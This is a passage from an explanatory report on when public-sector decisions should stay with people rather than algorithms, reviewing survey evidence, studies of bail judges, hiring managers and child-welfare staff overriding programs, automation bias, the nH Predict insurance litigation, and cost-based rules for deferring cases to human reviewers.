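When participants said what would change their minds, 53% of answers mentioned how well the system worked, 42% its effects on society, such as job losses, and 32% how people would use it. One person would accept an AI interviewer for government benefits if it screened applications but did not decide them. Hardly anyone said that nothing would change their mind. But the survey asked people to complete a sentence ending in "if", which encouraged them to name a condition even if they didn't have one.

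### Five qualities that predict acceptance

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a few qualities could predict public reactions. The researchers asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI. Each participant saw 12 of them and ticked whether each was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. They then rated how acceptable each was from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. About 70 people rated each one.

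| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give emotional support in a personal crisis | 4.25 | 37% | 58% | 20% |
| Issue traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.70 | 55% | 25% | 52% |
| Determine eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 20% | 60% |
| Act as someone's main psychologist | 3.14 | 81% | 42% | 31% |
| Hire staff without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 51% | 68% |
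| Decide asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 46% | 72% |
| Set criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 50% | 62% |

The five qualities predicted 91% of the variation in average acceptability across the 100 uses. This figure may be too high, because someone who dislikes a use may tick every bad quality on the list. The researchers therefore recalculated the qualities so that supporters and opponents of each use counted equally, and the qualities still predicted 47% of the variation.

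Participants were about as likely to say that AI reduced accountability in benefits decisions as in sentencing, but they found AI far less acceptable in sentencing, which they thought was much riskier. Among uses by organisations, if other qualities were equal, a use that everyone called unnatural would score about 2.6 points lower than one that nobody called unnatural. The equivalent difference for reduced accountability was only about 1 point.

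These ratings therefore give only modest support to the argument that people should make decisions because someone should answer for them. Unnaturalness mattered more, but it is a poor reason to leave decisions to people, since useful practices such as surgery under anaesthetic are also unnatural.

The wording also differed between questions. The sentencing question included the phrase "without human review", while the benefits question referred only to "using AI" to determine eligibility. Some participants may have assumed an official would check the benefits decision, which would explain part of the gap.

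### Room to negotiate

Researchers from Google and the polling company Ipsos gathered fuller explanations from 60 people in workshops in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in late 2019. Participants learned about AI for an hour, then discussed cases such as stroke diagnosis, credit scoring and job applications (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020, *A cold, technical decision-maker*). For each case they compared three systems, some more accurate and others whose decisions were easier to explain or appeal.

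Participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks and some complex technical ones, but unsuited to moral questions and to judging qualities that are hard to specify, such as whether an applicant would fit into a team. One German participant saw no need for a human judge in a parking case if the photograph was completely accurate. A British participant who worked in social housing thought a chatbot could tell tenants how to pay their rent, but wanted a person to deal with a tenant who couldn't pay it.

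Woodruff and colleagues use "negotiability" to mean the chance to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the usual criteria. People who appeal normally argue that the decision was wrong under the rules, but a driver who asks to have a fine waived may accept that she owes it. Many participants thought only a human could respond to such a request.

Some also liked that people are inconsistent. One American had called her credit card company twice in a day and received two different answers. This inconsistency helps customers who have time to keep calling, but not those who accept the first refusal, and staff may be kinder to people whose stories they find sympathetic. The researchers acknowledge that organisations automate partly to remove this kind of unfairness.

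Participants' belief that AI sees only black and white was reasonable in 2019. A language model can now read a tenant's whole explanation and suggest a payment plan. People who objected because a computer couldn't understand the explanation might therefore answer differently today, but those who wanted to appeal to somebody's compassion might still object.

### Reactions to a refusal

The political scientist Elina Treyger and her colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, asked 5,000 people to consider two bad outcomes. In one, a well-qualified candidate did not get a job. In the other, an unemployed worker was refused benefits and flagged for possible fraud. Some respondents read that a person had made the decision and others that a computer had.

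In both cases, people who read about a computer were much more likely to call the process unfair and inaccurate. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to say it wasn't transparent enough. The researchers call this an "algorithmic penalty".

Respondents then said what they would do in the worker's place. A third of those who read about a human official said they would do nothing about the refusal, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who read about a computer. Far more people said they would appeal if a computer had refused the worker, and a few more said they would go to court. This is encouraging for laws that offer human review only on request, but telling a researcher that one would appeal takes less effort than appealing.

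The penalty also depends on what people think of human officials. White respondents judged the computer more harshly than non-white respondents on most measures. The two groups differed little on bias. Non-white respondents did not trust the computer more to be unbiased, but they trusted people less. A right to a human decision may not be worth much to someone who expects an official to be prejudiced.

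Both scenarios ended badly, so the survey can't show whether people would object to a computer granting the benefit. If they wouldn't object, automating only approvals, as the Arizona and Texas insurance rules allow, might also avoid much of the resentment.

### Accuracy against enjoyment of the work

People may also want a decision to stay with a person because that person enjoys making it. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 Americans to imagine being a manager who assigns projects either to an employee or to an AI system. For each project, participants learned how much more or less accurate the employee would be than the AI and, on a scale from −100 to 100, how much she would enjoy it compared with her usual work.

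The researchers fitted this formula to the choices:

log-odds of choosing the employee = *a* + *b* × (employee's accuracy − AI's accuracy) + *c* × employee's enjoyment

The ratio *b*/*c* is the number of points of enjoyment that offset one point of accuracy. Among the 200 participants who weren't told how important the projects were, it was about 3.5. So if the AI was 10 points more accurate, about 35 extra points of enjoyment would offset its advantage. Participants gave enjoyment more weight when the employee would dislike the project than when she would like it.

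The other 600 participants also learned how high the stakes were. For them, it took about 30 points of enjoyment to offset a 10-point difference in accuracy at low stakes, 40 at medium stakes and 61 at high stakes.

This seems to conflict with the acceptability ratings, in which people most opposed AI where mistakes would be most serious. But the participants in this experiment knew how accurate the AI was, while people rating an AI judge had to guess. Part of the opposition to AI in serious cases may therefore come from doubt about its accuracy. The projects had no moral content, however, so people might still refuse to let an accurate AI sentence someone.

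Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they would have wanted an AI system's help in assigning the projects. Most would not, and about 20% were open to help from another person but not from AI. Their main reasons were that the choices were simple enough without help and that they felt they should make such decisions themselves. Only the second reason could still apply if the choices were harder. Collins and colleagues used language models to sort these answers and describe the results as suggestive.

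The researchers gave the same choices to 21 language models. The stakes affected most models' choices more than people's. At high stakes, five models always chose the more accurate worker when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted. If an employer let such a model assign work, staff might get less of the work they enjoy than they would under a human manager.

### Imagined systems and changing attitudes

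In most of this research, apart from the empathy experiments described earlier, participants judge systems they have never dealt with. They may rate the same "AI judge" differently depending on whether they picture a chatbot that invents facts or a carefully tested program. Their answers may also change after they have waited months for a human judge.

Most of the samples were American, but the broadest legal limits on automated decisions are European. An American survey can't show whether Germans agree with section 35a. The workshops included Finns and Germans, but 60 volunteers can't show how common a view is in any country.

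Attitudes also vary with experience. Eriksson and colleagues found that people who had used AI more were more accepting of it, with a modest correlation of 0.22. Mun and colleagues found more support among frequent users of generative AI, but less among people who knew more about AI ethics. Both studies questioned people only once, so they can't show whether using AI makes people more accepting or people who already like it use it more.

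Workers may disagree with the people they serve about which tasks AI should do. For example, a benefits officer may want AI to handle forms she finds dull, while a claimant wants her to read his. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked American workers which of 844 job tasks they wanted AI to automate, and 28% of the workers expressed fears or other negative views about using AI in their work.

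### Public opinion and the four grounds

Public opinion follows moral stakes more closely than the other three grounds for leaving a decision to a person, although people often seem worried about mistakes. People rate automated decisions much lower for asylum and sentencing than for traffic tickets. But they rate them almost the same for benefits as for tickets, even though a family whose claim is wrongly refused can lose its home. Allocating officials' time by these ratings would leave too little for benefits decisions.

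The public also cares about relationships, but people's views depend on how AI is used. Emotional support from AI in a crisis scored slightly above neutral, while an AI psychologist as the main source of support scored well below it. Compared with the AI psychologist, more people called the crisis support unnatural, but far fewer called it risky. Many people would apparently accept emotional support from AI as long as it didn't replace their therapist.

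The surveys rarely ask whether a statute lets an authority delegate its decisions to a machine, and majority support for automation would not give the authority that permission. People in the workshops did distinguish parking fines from requests for leniency, much as German law distinguishes bound decisions, where the law dictates the outcome, from discretionary ones.

Public opinion is least useful for finding new and unusual cases. Workshop participants worried about extenuating circumstances, and some feared being among the few people a system got wrong. Those are good reasons to let people explain themselves. But a driver can't tell from a refusal letter that the model's data included no incomes like hers, or was collected before the local factory closed. The office has to look for such cases itself, because the people affected may not know they have anything to complain about.

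## Whether people with discretion decide better than machines

An official who may override a program can correct its mistakes, but she can also replace its right answers with wrong ones. Most arguments for keeping a person in charge on grounds of competence assume that the corrections outweigh the new mistakes. Researchers have tested this assumption in studies of hiring managers, bail judges and child protection staff, and in many laboratory experiments.

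### Why overrides are hard to judge

Court and company records show what released defendants and hired applicants did, but not what the people who were jailed or rejected would have done. This makes it hard to compare people's decisions with those a program would have made.

A judge may also override a program without disagreeing with any of its predictions. If she thinks the city jails too many people, she will release some defendants whom the program would detain, and more of those she releases will probably miss court. That reflects how she weighs liberty against risk, not how well she judges which defendants are likely to miss court. To measure that skill, a researcher has to compare her with a program that releases the same share of people.

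People with discretion may have aims besides accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to their usual rate shortly afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. The judges were apparently protecting themselves from criticism. Someone who looked only at how often they agreed with the program could mistake this for growing trust in it.

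### Hiring managers who overruled a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms gradually introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whoever they preferred. Turnover was a serious problem, since the typical worker who left had stayed only 99 days, including weeks of paid training.

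After a location introduced the test, its new workers stayed about 25% longer. The researchers then counted exceptions, in which a manager hired one applicant and passed over another with a better rating. The 445 managers made, on average, about 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer.

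This pattern could have innocent explanations. A manager might hire a yellow applicant because every green one has turned the job down, and the data did not include job offers. But the pattern also held where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. A manager might also have noticed that one month's green applicants were unusually weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. These greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

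In the six firms that recorded output per hour, there was no sign that exceptions raised it, so the data don't support the explanation that managers chose less loyal workers for their higher output.

These managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to find out when their impressions were wrong. A head nurse who works beside her recruits every day might learn more from her mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's impressions may be more useful in jobs that require skill or teamwork.

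### Bail judges who overruled a risk score

Bail decisions are a clearer test of predictive skill, because the law may give the judge only one aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large American city where judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before the case ends. A program gave the judges a recommendation, along with a score from 1 to 6 for each risk. The same method would be harder to apply to sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims at once.

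The researchers measured the effect of each judge's discretion like this:

effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − program's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them (20%) miss court or commit a new offence. If the program had released the 80 defendants with the lowest scores and 14 of them (17.5%) had done so, the judge's discretion would have raised misconduct by 2.5 percentage points. If she had differed from the program only in how many people she was willing to release, the increase would be zero.

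The 80 people the program would release include some whom the judge kept in jail. The city assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done if released. For example, strict judges might release 80% of the defendants below a certain score, with 12% of those released misbehaving, while lenient judges release 90%, with 13% misbehaving. Extending this trend suggests that about 14% would misbehave if judges released everyone below that score. Repeating this for different scores gives the program's likely results at each release rate. Without a method like this, the data would be consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the program.

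The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the program would have done, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges could have achieved a lower misconduct rate by choosing their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new offences, and when they separated defendants by race and age.

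It would be hard to pick out the successful judges in advance. They resembled their colleagues in experience, politics and background, except that fewer had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the program about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. A chief judge who gave more freedom to senior judges, or to those who rarely overrode the program, would probably choose the wrong people. She would need to track what happened to the defendants to find out which judges were successful.

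### Child welfare staff who saw the wrong score

Both of those studies tested people against a program that worked as intended, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined what happened when one broke down. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a program gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's contact with public services. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the program marked the case for mandatory investigation, and staff could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

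The county later discovered that some database searches had wrongly returned zeros, so a parent with a long history of contact could appear to have none. As a result, the program had shown staff the wrong score in some cases. The researchers could recalculate the scores and see how staff had responded to the errors.

Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated about 30% of those whose score was correct or too high and almost 60% of those whose score was too low. They usually seem to have been right to investigate the cases with scores that were too low, because more than half of those investigations led the agency to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the others.

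Staff were less successful at resisting false alarms. They investigated 66% of all cases that the program marked as mandatory and 57% of those it should not have marked, so they did notice some of the errors. Families might object to the unnecessary visits, but a cautious worker might accept them because they usually do less harm than a missed case of abuse.

De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the recalculated score as the correct one, so their study shows that people could recover information the program was missing because of a fault. It doesn't show that they could have made better decisions than a working program. The researchers also couldn't rerun events to find out which features of the hotline helped.

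### What the successful overriders knew

The hotline staff had heard the call and could open the records the program should have drawn its figures from. If a family's score looked low, a worker could check the earlier referrals. Staff also had time to do this, and they had learned to assess families before the program was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all this probably helped, and ask whether people who started later, and had always worked with the score on the screen, would do as well.

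The better bail judges also appear to have used information the program lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also more likely to release people on conditions such as counselling or drug treatment, so they may have prevented some misconduct as well as predicted it.

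The weaker judges had access to much of the same extra information, but it made their decisions worse. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from court staff about a particular defendant. They also overreacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants.

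Extra information therefore justifies an override only if it bears on the outcome and the person using it knows how much weight it deserves. Having it isn't enough, as Meehl's warning about the broken leg suggests. The hiring managers also had extra information, from CVs and interviews.

The advantage people get from having information that machines lack may also shrink. The hotline program used administrative records, the bail program added up points, and the hiring test scored a questionnaire. A language model could read an interviewer's notes about a defendant's drug use, so it could use information that only the judge used to have. Somebody would still have to conduct the interview, and the defendant would have to answer honestly.

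### Experiments that combined people with AI

Field studies are rare, but many experiments have people make decisions with help from a machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together.

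The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. Values around 0.2 usually count as small, and those around 0.5 as medium.

| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people did better than AI alone | +0.46 |
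| The same, where AI did better than people alone | −0.54 |

AI made people better at their tasks, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. When the AI was better, people must have rejected good advice often enough to lose much of the AI's advantage.

Two tasks from one of the pooled studies show the difference. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. Someone who can't recognise a fake review has little basis for judging whether the AI has recognised one.

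This is a problem for anyone who wants people to check machines more as machines become more capable. If the pattern continues, giving people the final say will reduce accuracy on each task where AI overtakes them. Showing reviewers an explanation of the AI's output, or its confidence, made no significant difference on average.

The results varied widely between experiments, and many participants were online workers or students with no stake in the outcome. Combinations of people and machines did better on tasks such as writing than on choices from a fixed list, though the gain on tasks like writing could have been due to chance.

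The experiments also predate today's language models. A modern system can write out its reasons for refusing a benefit, and the reviewer can check them against the file, which isn't possible with only a score. But the experiment with GPT-4o's moral advice suggested that fluent reasons can also make a bad refusal harder to spot. We can't tell from studies of bail scores and bird photographs which effect is larger.

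### How review becomes nominal

Although the bail judges interfered too much, reviewers can also trust a program too readily. This automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A benefits officer makes an omission error if she overlooks a problem because the program did not flag it, and a commission error if she acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it in the file. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they were.

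The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to disregard a program after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, such as whether an engine has failed, and aversion in predictions of what people will do, where even the best forecaster is often wrong. An agency therefore can't assume its staff will err in the same direction on every task.

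Complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse, but even an unbiased reviewer can miss mistakes if she has too little time. Suppose a program handles 400 files a week and gets 5% of them, or 20, wrong. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, checking every file would take 100 hours. A reviewer with a 35-hour week can check 140 files. If she picks them at random, she will see about seven of the mistakes. If she has to sign all 400, she has about five minutes for each, compared with the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent per case.

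Agreeing with a program is also usually easier than disagreeing with it. At the Allegheny hotline, a worker could follow a mandatory recommendation on her own but needed approval to depart from it. Under Nevada's plan for unemployment rulings, a referee would trigger an investigation only by revising the program's draft. Such arrangements may prevent careless overrides, which the bail and hiring studies suggest are common, but staff also learn that accepting the output causes no trouble. If a manager then sets a target for how closely decisions should match the program's, a reviewer who finds a mistake has a reason to keep quiet about it.

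### Nursing-home care and nH Predict

A dispute over care for older Americans shows how these pressures might combine. Medicare Advantage is a form of public health insurance run by private companies, which decide how long to pay for a patient's stay in a nursing home. Many of these insurers used NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, bought in 2020. NaviHealth's program, nH Predict, compared each patient with similar people in a database of six million and predicted the day she could leave.

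Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, described Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The program predicted that she would need 16.6 days of treatment. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying, although her medical notes recorded that she was in severe pain and couldn't dress herself or go to the toilet without help. More than a year later, a federal judge found that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment.

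A doctor was involved in her case, which might have satisfied a rule that only required a physician to take part. Two days before the refusal, a medical director at NaviHealth cited the figure of 16.6 days when asserting that she no longer qualified for care. NaviHealth told the reporters that it used the tool as a guide to patients' needs, not to decide on coverage.

STAT (2023) reported that NaviHealth employees complained internally in 2021 that their superiors were blocking their attempts to override the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Some of the patients were still ill enough to need daily infusions. STAT later reported that UnitedHealth had pressured medical staff to end payments in line with the algorithm. If this is accurate, the staff had noticed errors and tried to correct them, so training them to resist automation bias would not have helped.

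Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarises their allegations, including that employees had to follow nH Predict's criteria or risk losing their jobs. UnitedHealth denied using the program at all. The judge had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so the order doesn't establish any of them.

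The patients also alleged that over 90% of refused claims were reversed on appeal. Even if that is right, the figure covers only the refusals that patients appealed, so it isn't the program's error rate. If 20 of 1,000 refused patients appeal and 18 win, 90% of appeals succeed, but nobody has examined the other 980 refusals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, though some with equally strong cases may have been too ill to try.

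The court rejected most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on, but it allowed two claims about the insurance contract to continue. UnitedHealth's documents stated that its clinical staff and physicians "make decisions on the health care services you receive", so the plaintiffs could argue that the company had promised them a human decision and broken its promise. This argument doesn't depend on whether the program was accurate. The court later allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence from the company because the case depended on that promise (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026). In May 2026 it reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

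### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who signs a decision she couldn't realistically change may still get the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, a human operator can take the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators got much of the blame, although poorly designed controls had made it hard for them to understand what was happening.

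A moral crumple zone puts the blame on the wrong person. This may be harder to notice than a responsibility gap, where there is nobody to blame, because an investigation that ends with a careless clerk being blamed appears to have succeeded. If a benefits officer with five minutes for each file approves a wrongful refusal, the agency can say that a trained official reviewed the case, discipline her, and keep both the program and the five-minute limit.

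The risk of blame can also influence the decision itself. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) points out that judges' decisions changed even when the program's predictions did not, so the judges were not only responding to new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, who can point to the recommendation if the defendant commits a crime.

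In that study the protection encouraged judges to release people, which may well have been good. But it would encourage reviewers to follow any recommendation, because when something goes wrong, they can put part of the blame on the program only if they followed it. Threatening reviewers with harsher punishment for bad outcomes could therefore make them agree with the program more often, unless the agency also holds them accountable for errors they approve.

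### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches have the same basic weakness:

1. The policies permit an agency to use a risky algorithm on the ground that a person will catch its mistakes.
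2. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
3. So the policies give agencies and the public a false sense of security, and help flawed algorithms into use.

In his view, requiring "meaningful" review doesn't solve the problem. Review is usually called meaningful if reviewers can override the system, understand how it works and don't rely on it too much. Judges and many other officials can already override these systems, and they often use that power badly. The other two conditions are very hard to meet.

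Human discretion has helped to answer some objections to automated tools. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both accepted risk scores in sentencing partly because judges kept their discretion. Allegheny County defended its program by saying it would have few unintended harmful effects because staff were willing to use their own judgement.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than full automation. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then have to be able to examine this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before using the algorithm. Adding a reviewer would not make a tool acceptable if it violates people's rights or is untrustworthy.

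Defenders of review can first object to comparing people who use AI with the better of the two alone. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, people with AI did worse than that standard but clearly better than people alone. If the law or a standing reason requires an official to decide, the agency can't choose the machine alone, so the relevant comparison is with an unaided official. This is a good argument for giving officials AI, but it doesn't show that officials make an otherwise unsafe program safe, which is the assumption Green attacks.

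They can also point to the Allegheny hotline, which Green acknowledges as an exception. Staff there limited the damage from a fault that nobody had planned for, whereas a fully automated system would have acted on every wrong score. Studies of a program in normal operation leave out this benefit. But the staff seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the system was broken. Only a check of the system itself revealed the fault, which supports Green's view that agencies should not leave oversight to the people handling the files.

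Another argument for human review is that it does more than catch errors. A woman who has lost her benefits may want someone to hear her explanation and answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the program. Green's evidence about accuracy doesn't refute this argument, but a cursory review wouldn't give her what she wants, because a reviewer with five minutes and no real power to disagree can't hear her properly or fairly answer for the result.

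Green's own proposal has a similar limit. The agency would write the justification for a tool it already wants to buy, and voters might approve one that works badly for a small group of claimants. Even a careful public review would happen before the program processed her file. If the program then made a mistake about her circumstances, she would still need somebody with the time and authority to correct it.

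## How to sort a caseload between people and machines

A public office can't give every file the time that a proper review takes, so it has to choose which files its staff will read. The four grounds for leaving a decision to a person suggest an order for making that choice:

1. **Law.** A person decides every case in which the law requires a human decision.
2. **Standing reasons.** Of the remaining cases, a person decides those in which someone has a claim to a human decision however well a machine would do.
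3. **Expected cost.** The office refers each case still left if a person's decision would probably cost less than the machine's, counting both mistakes and staff time.

The order matters because the last step weighs only mistakes against hours. A council may not break a statute to save money, so a case that the law reserves for people should never reach that step. The step would also leave out any standing reason for a person to decide.

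Moral stakes and relationships can matter at either of the last two steps, because they give reasons of both competence and standing. Novelty is usually part of the cost calculation. But when a rule leaves a question open, as with the delivery robot in the paid bay, someone with authority to make policy needs to decide the case.

The same request can stop at different steps in different countries. In Germany, section 35a reserves a hardship waiver for an official, while in Canada the same waiver might fall under the lower impact levels and go to a machine.

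Reserving cases for standing reasons also takes staff time. Every 100 cases reserved for a 30-minute human decision take 50 hours, which staff can't then spend correcting the machine's mistakes. A council should therefore publish its list of reserved cases with a reason for each, and ask whether that reason would still hold if a machine outperformed its best official. If it wouldn't, the case belongs in the cost calculation.

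Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021), in *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government*, sort by type of decision instead. They want more human control where relevant information is unstructured, unknown in advance or missing from past data, where it is unclear which law applies, or where values compete. They accept full automation only if the law leaves little or no discretion and nobody would reasonably expect negative effects. Their list helps an office find the types of decision that need attention, but the condition on negative effects would rule out automating almost any refusal. Sorting by type can also miss an unusual case among routine ones.

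### Chow's rule

The cost calculation builds on a rule for automatic classification that C. K. Chow published in 1970. Under this rule, if a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining from an answer carries a penalty of *c*, a program should abstain whenever the expected penalty of its best answer is at least *c*.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and *c* = 0.2. The program answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" if it is below 20%, and otherwise abstains. It doesn't have to distinguish a probability of 88% from one of 96%, because it answers "yes" in both cases.

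The program still has to identify correctly which cases to hand to a person. Chow's rule gives the best result only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes as impossible in practice. The probabilities are particularly hard to estimate with deep neural networks, according to *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023).

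Chow's rule also assigns a penalty, *c*, to abstaining but doesn't model what happens next. If an official then decides the case wrongly, the rule doesn't account for that error unless somebody has included it in *c*.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer fills this gap. The program learns from people's past decisions as well as from the correct answers, so it can estimate who is more likely to be right about a particular file. In the basic version, which Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) set out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, the program refers a file if:

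P(person is right | file) ≥ P(machine is right | file)

The machine's and the person's chances of being right both depend on the file. A benefits officer may read payslips very well but struggle with the accounts of a small business. If the machine is equally unsure about both, it might refer the payslips to the officer and keep the accounts. The officer may also have information that the machine doesn't.

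The basic version treats the officer's time as free. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) adds a penalty to the person's expected error, which can represent the cost of a review. It also allows a separate penalty for decisions by the machine. An office could use this second penalty to represent a standing reason for a person to decide, for example by adding £500 whenever a machine decides about someone's home. But those cases would still go to the machine once human review became expensive or unreliable enough, and someone with a real claim to a human decision shouldn't lose it because the office is short of staff.

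The method needs files where the office knows both the person's decision and the right answer. Discretionary decisions rarely have a right answer, but a council could count a decision as a mistake if it falls outside the permissible range or relies on wrong facts. Three experienced officers could separately apply that definition to a sample of files. This would measure how far the officers agree, though, and they might agree on a wrong verdict because they share a prejudice.

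### A worked example

Suppose a council receives 10,000 hardship requests a year that neither the law nor a standing reason reserves for a person. All the figures here are invented. The council puts the cost of a wrong decision at £2,000, including the harm to the applicant. A person decides 5% of cases wrongly, and a 30-minute review costs £40 in staff time. The expected cost of referring a case is therefore:

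0.05 × £2,000 + £40 = £140

The expected cost of leaving it to the machine is the machine's error risk multiplied by £2,000. The two are equal when that risk is 7%, so referral pays above 7%. The same threshold can be written as:

threshold = person's error rate + (cost of review ÷ cost of a mistake) = 5% + 2% = 7%

Most of the threshold comes from the person's mistakes. If a council ignored them, it would refer every request with a risk above 2% to a person. It would then be paying staff to make worse decisions than the machine on requests with a risk between 2% and 5%.

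The 5% is an average, so the threshold should vary by type of file. If staff get 12% of requests from self-employed people wrong, the threshold for those requests is 14%. A council that considers a wrong refusal much worse than a wrong waiver should also require more certainty before it lets the machine refuse.

Suppose 1,200 requests exceed the 7% threshold. Reviewing them takes 600 hours. The machine decides the other 8,800, and if their average risk is 2%, it gets about 176 wrong, at a cost of £352,000. Reviewing all 8,800 would cost about £1.23 million, counting the reviewers' own mistakes, so the council accepts the machine's errors. The people affected by those errors didn't agree to them and still need a way to appeal.

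### When the office has half the hours

If staff have only 300 hours, the council might cut reviews to 15 minutes, at a cost of £20 each. Suppose the rushed reviewers get 15% of cases wrong. A referral then costs 0.15 × £2,000 + £20 = £320, and the threshold rises to 16%.

The machine should now keep every request with a risk between 7% and 16%, even though it has not improved. A council could justify more automation by giving its reviewers less time. Anyone auditing the system should ask how the council arrived at the human error rate and whether longer reviews would lower it.

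The council could instead review fewer requests properly. Suppose half of the 1,200 have a risk of 10% and the other half a risk of 30%. The options compare as follows:

| How the council handles the 1,200 requests | Staff hours | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The machine decides them all | 0 | £480,000 |
| Staff review them all for 15 minutes | 300 | £384,000 |
| Staff review the riskier 600 for 15 minutes | 150 | £312,000 |
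| Staff review the riskier 600 for 30 minutes | 300 | £204,000 |
| Staff review them all for 30 minutes | 600 | £168,000 |

With 300 hours, careful reviews of the riskier half cost little more than half as much as quick reviews of everything, but this depends on the mix of cases. If all 1,200 had a risk of 30%, quick reviews of everything would cost £384,000 and careful reviews of half £444,000. A council should therefore measure how quickly mistakes increase as reviews get shorter, perhaps by giving comparable files to reviewers with different time limits.

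Reviewers' accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Their program tracks a reviewer's recent accuracy and adjusts its referrals accordingly. Once deployed, it can learn this accuracy only from referred cases whose answers someone later verifies.

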